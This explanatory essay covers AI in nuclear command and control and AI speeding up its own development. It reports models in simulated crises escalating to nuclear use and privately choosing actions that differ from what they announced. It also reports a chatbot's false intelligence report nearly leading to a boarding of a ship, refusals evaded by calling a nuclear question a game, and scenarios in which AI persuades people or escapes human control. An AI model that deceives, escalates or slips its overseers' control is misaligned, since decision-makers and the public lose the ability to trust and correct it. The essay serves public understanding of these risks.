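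In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. Only Congress can change this law. It also protects the checks that show an order is genuine, but it contains much less about the information a president sees before giving one. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. A later president can replace that policy without Congress's approval.

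On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on the subject for the first time, adopting a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. No state with nuclear weapons voted for it, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, so China abstained a year after its promise in Lima.

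The US, Britain and France had already promised not to let machines launch missiles. The resolution covers whole systems, from sensors to radio links, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation also objected to international rules for AI, saying that another resolution, on military AI in general, risked "creating a global governance regime". General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the 2025 text put the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that opened in September 2026, according to a document collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

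Russia has already automated part of its nuclear launch process without modern AI. The Soviet Union began running a system called Perimeter in the mid-1980s, in case an American attack killed its leaders before they could respond. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership had to switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the system lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. The former officers say Soviet planners considered a version with nobody in the bunker and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed.

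Perimeter shows that a government can have a serious reason to automate part of the decision. It may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trust that their forces can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. *AI Arms and Influence*, by the strategy professor Kenneth Payne (2026), cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may also be more credible because people have less control over them. That incentive would remain if every government renewed its promises. But Soviet planners kept people at the last step even when they most feared a surprise attack, which is some reason to expect other governments to do the same.

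### Petrov and the Chinese ship

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, and relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

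Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system well and considered it unfinished. The ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars, so saying that he alone prevented a war is an exaggeration. But a report of an attack would have left them very little time to find the mistake.

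In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the American military nearly acted on a false intelligence report that came partly from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a CNN investigation, describes the report, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's findings, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report.

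The military planned to board the ship, not attack it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages of a CNN story in which two sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the intelligence report, found that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off.

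The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN didn't say what the ship was really carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted, and it might only have protested. The case didn't involve nuclear command and control, but it matters here because two nuclear powers came close to an armed confrontation over a mistake that people approved at several stages.

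Petrov could check his satellites against a separate set of sensors, and he knew which machine had raised the alarm. Officials who read the report on the ship apparently learned only at the last moment that the chatbot had contributed to it. The report's standard format probably made this worse by presenting a chatbot's guess as if it were an analyst's finding.

Checks help much less if they all rely on the same AI. Suppose each of two analysts wrongly confirms a false report one time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one false report in 10,000. If both ask the same chatbot and accept its answer, they may make the same mistake, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in 100. People may also check less carefully when a machine has already given an answer. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found people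 relying on AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks the usual focus on human control of launches overlooks this. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warns that AI may create "false confidence" in the information leaders rely on. He wants governments to examine intelligence and conventional military systems too, because their output can influence a nuclear decision. The report on the Chinese ship came from a system of this kind.

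### Twenty-one simulated crises

AI can also mislead leaders by giving bad advice, even when its facts are correct. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash handle nuclear crises. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

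On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An action at the nuclear level also had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model intended. Only that model was told the escalation was an accident.

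At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. A model threatened a strategic strike against the other country in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing slightly less extreme actions. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited".

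Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures, of about 75% for tactical use and half for strategic threats, probably because it counts players instead of games. The rate for games is higher because a game counts as nuclear even if only one side goes nuclear. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, an average of 76%.

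GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline, but in all of its appearances in games with one. A test without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it was, and a real nuclear crisis would have plenty of time pressure. None of the models chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing.

However, Payne's rules gave the models a reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but a player could often improve its chances of winning by escalating slightly further than its opponent. The study included only 21 games, and the models are now out of date. The crisis scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so Payne couldn't fully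 separate the effects of the two.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) adds that such games are evidence about models, not about how people would behave. Panda and Reddie think the models learned to escalate from what people have written. Nuclear strategists write far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but it wouldn't make the models' advice safer, since a model that learned to escalate from books could still advise a general to do so.

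The models might also be more cautious in a real crisis than in a game. In tests for *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The refusals are reassuring, but a military planner could get around them the same way, by calling the question an exercise.

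Payne had no human players to compare with the models. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. His own results are good evidence that these models are unreliable advisers under pressure, but don't show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He was more concerned that militaries already use such models to support decisions.

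### Breaking into the system

The military keeps its most sensitive networks separate from the internet, which makes them much harder to attack because an intruder can't search for them online and try to log in. To succeed, attackers usually need inside help, physical access or long preparation.

Staff have to install updates, replace parts and move files on isolated systems, and any of these can introduce malicious software. In 2008 a USB drive infected the US military's classified networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that wasn't connected to the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes had a similar weakness, since its agents reached the internet through the one service that was supposed to make internet access unnecessary. Isolation also can't stop someone from feeding false signals to a sensor, which has to receive data from outside to work.

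Even an intruder inside the network would find it very hard to launch a missile. The crews expect a valid coded order and must act together, so the attacker would have to forge the order or bypass the crews. It would probably be easier to create a false warning or cut communications. In October 2010 an equipment fault broke normal contact with 50 American nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about an hour. This happened in peacetime and had no further consequences, but the same fault during a crisis could look like the start of an attack. Loss of contact is also one of the conditions Perimeter reportedly checks for.

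AI makes these attacks more plausible because it is becoming very good at finding flaws in software. The US is also replacing old nuclear communications equipment, some of which used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, with modern digital systems. The new systems are more capable and easier to repair, but they contain much more software for an attacker to study. Defenders can also use AI to find the flaws first, and outside attackers can't easily get a copy of the system to practise on, as they can with most companies' systems.

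### The case for more AI

AI could also make nuclear accidents less likely. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), which the US State Department commissioned, covers the benefits as well as the risks. A modern image-recognition system might have recognised the sunlight that set off the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. AI could also compare sensor data faster than people can, leaving a president more of the few available minutes to think.

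But even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a system checks its data once a minute and is wrong one time in a million. It will raise a false alarm about once every two years:

525,600 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.53 a year.

If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, about 99.8% of alarms will be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 98% of the remaining alarms would still be false. Officers would see an alarm only about every 19 years, so they might be much more inclined to believe it. Engineers also have no data from a real nuclear attack to use in training or testing the system.

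Extra time helps only if leaders use it to check the warning. The other side may also use AI to plan faster or to find hidden missiles and submarines, and a country that fears losing its weapons has more reason to use them early. SIPRI reports that Chinese experts worry about AI weakening deterrence in this way. A country with submarines that can survive an attack doesn't have to respond before the first missiles land, so its leaders could gain time more simply by not planning to.

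The best use of AI may be to look for reasons why a warning is wrong. A model that searched for harmless explanations would have been useful to the officials who received the report on the Chinese ship. It could also lead officials to dismiss a real attack, but a president with surviving submarines could still respond later, while nobody could take back a launch based on a false alarm.

### A person in control, with the wrong facts

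On this evidence, false or misleading information is the most pressing danger. Intelligence staff already use chatbots in their daily work, and military planes have taken off because of one chatbot's mistake. Governments, however, have strong reasons to keep the final decision for themselves, and a break-in would have to defeat several separate protections to cause a launch. A break-in could become the greater worry if AI gets much better at hacking while the new nuclear systems are still untested.

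Promises of human control would not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because people asked the chatbot for its opinion, passed on the report and prepared the operation. A more useful rule would require every intelligence report to state which findings came from AI, and someone to check those findings against the original evidence, without using the same model, before anyone acted on them. This would take time, which commanders have little of in a war. But the officials who stopped the boarding found the error once they looked.

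The chatbot wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Hinton is more worried about an AI that would try to, and he expects it to get its way mainly by persuading people. It wouldn't need launch codes if the people who had them already trusted its reports.

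## How close AI is to improving itself without people

According to Kennedy, Hinton thinks AI is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human work, and he doesn't want this to happen without enough regulation. Her article conflates this with self-copying, which is much easier. A model's weights are a large file, and an agent with the right access could copy them to another machine. Copying may speed up research because many copies can try different ideas at once, but no model gets better until one of those ideas works.

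Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for the stage where people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner. He says it won't begin at one particular moment. AI is already useful to AI researchers, but that alone isn't recursive self-improvement.

### From writing code to running the laboratory

AI could take over the work of developing models in four stages, which overlap in practice.

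1. AI writes the code, while people decide what to build.
2. AI runs the experiments. People choose a question, and agents set up the test, fix what goes wrong and report the result.
3. AI chooses the research, including which ideas deserve scarce computing power.
4. No people are needed, so the work would continue if the staff went home.

The leading companies have reached the first stage. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). In one common economic model, where coding and everything else matter equally, eight times as much code and no more of anything else would produce √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research. Every model Kwa considered gave more than twice as much research. He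 assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

The second stage has begun. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Interns usually work on questions that other people have chosen.

The third stage is mostly still to come. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarises METR's recent work at Anthropic. Researchers there did describe "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

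### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about self-improvement in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

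Good thought the explosion was beyond question, but it depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, the total time for all the doublings is

12 + 8.4 + 5.9 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

The first five doublings take about 33 months, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining seven months. No real technology could double infinitely many times, so the result means that progress would keep speeding up until it hit a limit the model leaves out, such as a shortage of electricity.

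If r is 1.1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit. AI would still improve roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in about 16 years, compared with 39 months if r were 0.7. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether the transformation is sudden or slow enough that governments might have time to manage it.

### Chips, experiments and judgement

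In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) offers a way to estimate what r depends on. She assumes that research needs labour and computing power for experiments in about equal measure. Under that assumption, doubling the labour alone makes research √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast.

Suppose AI does nearly all the research, and each doubling of its capability doubles the labour it supplies. If the next doubling takes as much research as the last, r is 1 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.7. But researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so the next doubling may take more. If it takes 56% more, r is 1.56 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.1.

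Cotra may be too generous in assuming that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A large training run takes weeks or months however quickly an agent thinks. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, extra labour wouldn't speed up research at all, and r would be above 1 whenever ideas got harder to find.

If computing power for experiments doubled along with labour, research would go twice as fast, and r would fall to about 0.8 even with the harder ideas. But companies need years to build chip factories and power stations, so computing power couldn't keep pace as the doublings got shorter. An explosion could therefore start with r below 1 and then slow down.

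Judgement also matters more when chips are scarce, because ten thousand agents pursuing the same unpromising idea use up computing power that could have tested a better one. This is why the third stage is so important, and why a company that had automated all its coding might still depend on a few people who are good at choosing experiments.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be checked, such as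 writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

METR relied partly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One possible reason is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent gains look too large.

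METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. One candidate is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that three of four measures had accelerated and that reasoning models were behind it. People came up with reasoning models, so that part of the speed-up isn't AI improving itself.

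If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, guessed in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that better software had driven about half of recent AI progress and computing power the rest. If computing power's contribution stays the same, software progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). By Cotra's rule, this takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. She gives a range of four to nine, and thinks the true figure may now be about ten because the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

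Both sides can use this calculation. It suggests that AI already does an enormous amount of research work, but also that ten times the labour only doubles progress, as we would expect if there were strong bottlenecks.

We can't determine r from a single doubling of the pace, because the pace may still be rising or may have jumped once and levelled off. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating r.

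Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible given how closely the companies are racing, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

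METR's staff did not obviously want to find a large effect. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup.

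In August Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

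In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its flotation filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's results show that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's results may not settle this, because the threshold concerns overall progress, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The filing is useful mainly as evidence that people who have seen the redacted data expect the acceleration to continue and were willing to tell investors so.

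### Work that is harder to mark

METR's headline figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how they relate to broader real-world ability, according to Bot Mutiny. The figure may therefore overstate how much the models have improved at research.

Many benchmarks can also show little further improvement, because Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

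Anthropic's data is also harder for outsiders to assess because it includes models the company hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The third stage is especially hard to test. Researchers can check a program by running tests on it, but they can't know whether an experiment was worth running until they have used the computing power, and even then they may disagree about what the result means. A laboratory that let a model with poor judgement choose its experiments could spend months going in the wrong direction.

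But a model can make employees faster without matching them, since even a flawed draft can save a day's work. This would explain how AI could double the pace at Anthropic without yet making highly significant contributions by itself. AI seems able to help researchers a great deal, but not yet to replace them.

### When it might happen

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that if trends held, AI agents might in under a decade match people at difficult research projects that take months. Many forecasts are now much shorter. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz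 puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against expecting superintelligence that year.

AI lab staff have long expected rapid progress. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's official forecast that AI able to work like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive by early 2027. It would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or physical processes could hold it back.

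At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who expects a high risk of AI takeover within three years, told the audience there were "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months", Field reports. Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". In a podcast around the same time, Christiano called for a pause until AI companies are much better at alignment and security.

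Cotra writes that METR's results, taken at face value, point to much shorter timelines than most researchers outside the AI labs had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Mowshowitz reports that the team has since shortened its timelines dramatically, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

People also forecast different events. Mowshowitz separates AI that can take over AI research from AI that could automate all white-collar work, and expects the first to lead quickly to the second, as Good's argument also implies. Anyone who expects automated AI research soon but thinks other office work will last for decades must therefore doubt an intelligence explosion.

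Insiders and outsiders both have weaknesses as forecasters. People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to join a frontier company, and their colleagues there tend to agree with them. But insiders also see unreleased models, and outsiders have badly underestimated AI before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. METR's results are a good reason for outsiders to move their dates earlier, though they don't by themselves justify a date of 2027.

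### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, he warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, in Business Quarter, reports that he indicated these principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

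The G20 is a sensible place to try this because both the United States and China belong to it. But if Todd's extrapolation is right, Claude could be leading Anthropic's research while governments are still negotiating. A domestic law might be quicker, and could apply to companies working in Britain without American or Chinese agreement.

Burnham's line is also harder to check than Anthropic's. A company's pace can double while its staff still make every important decision, and staff can gradually lose control without any jump in pace if they approve whatever the AI recommends because they no longer have the time or knowledge to disagree. An agreement would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as whether to start training a successor, and give inspectors a way to find out whether anyone had seriously considered saying no.
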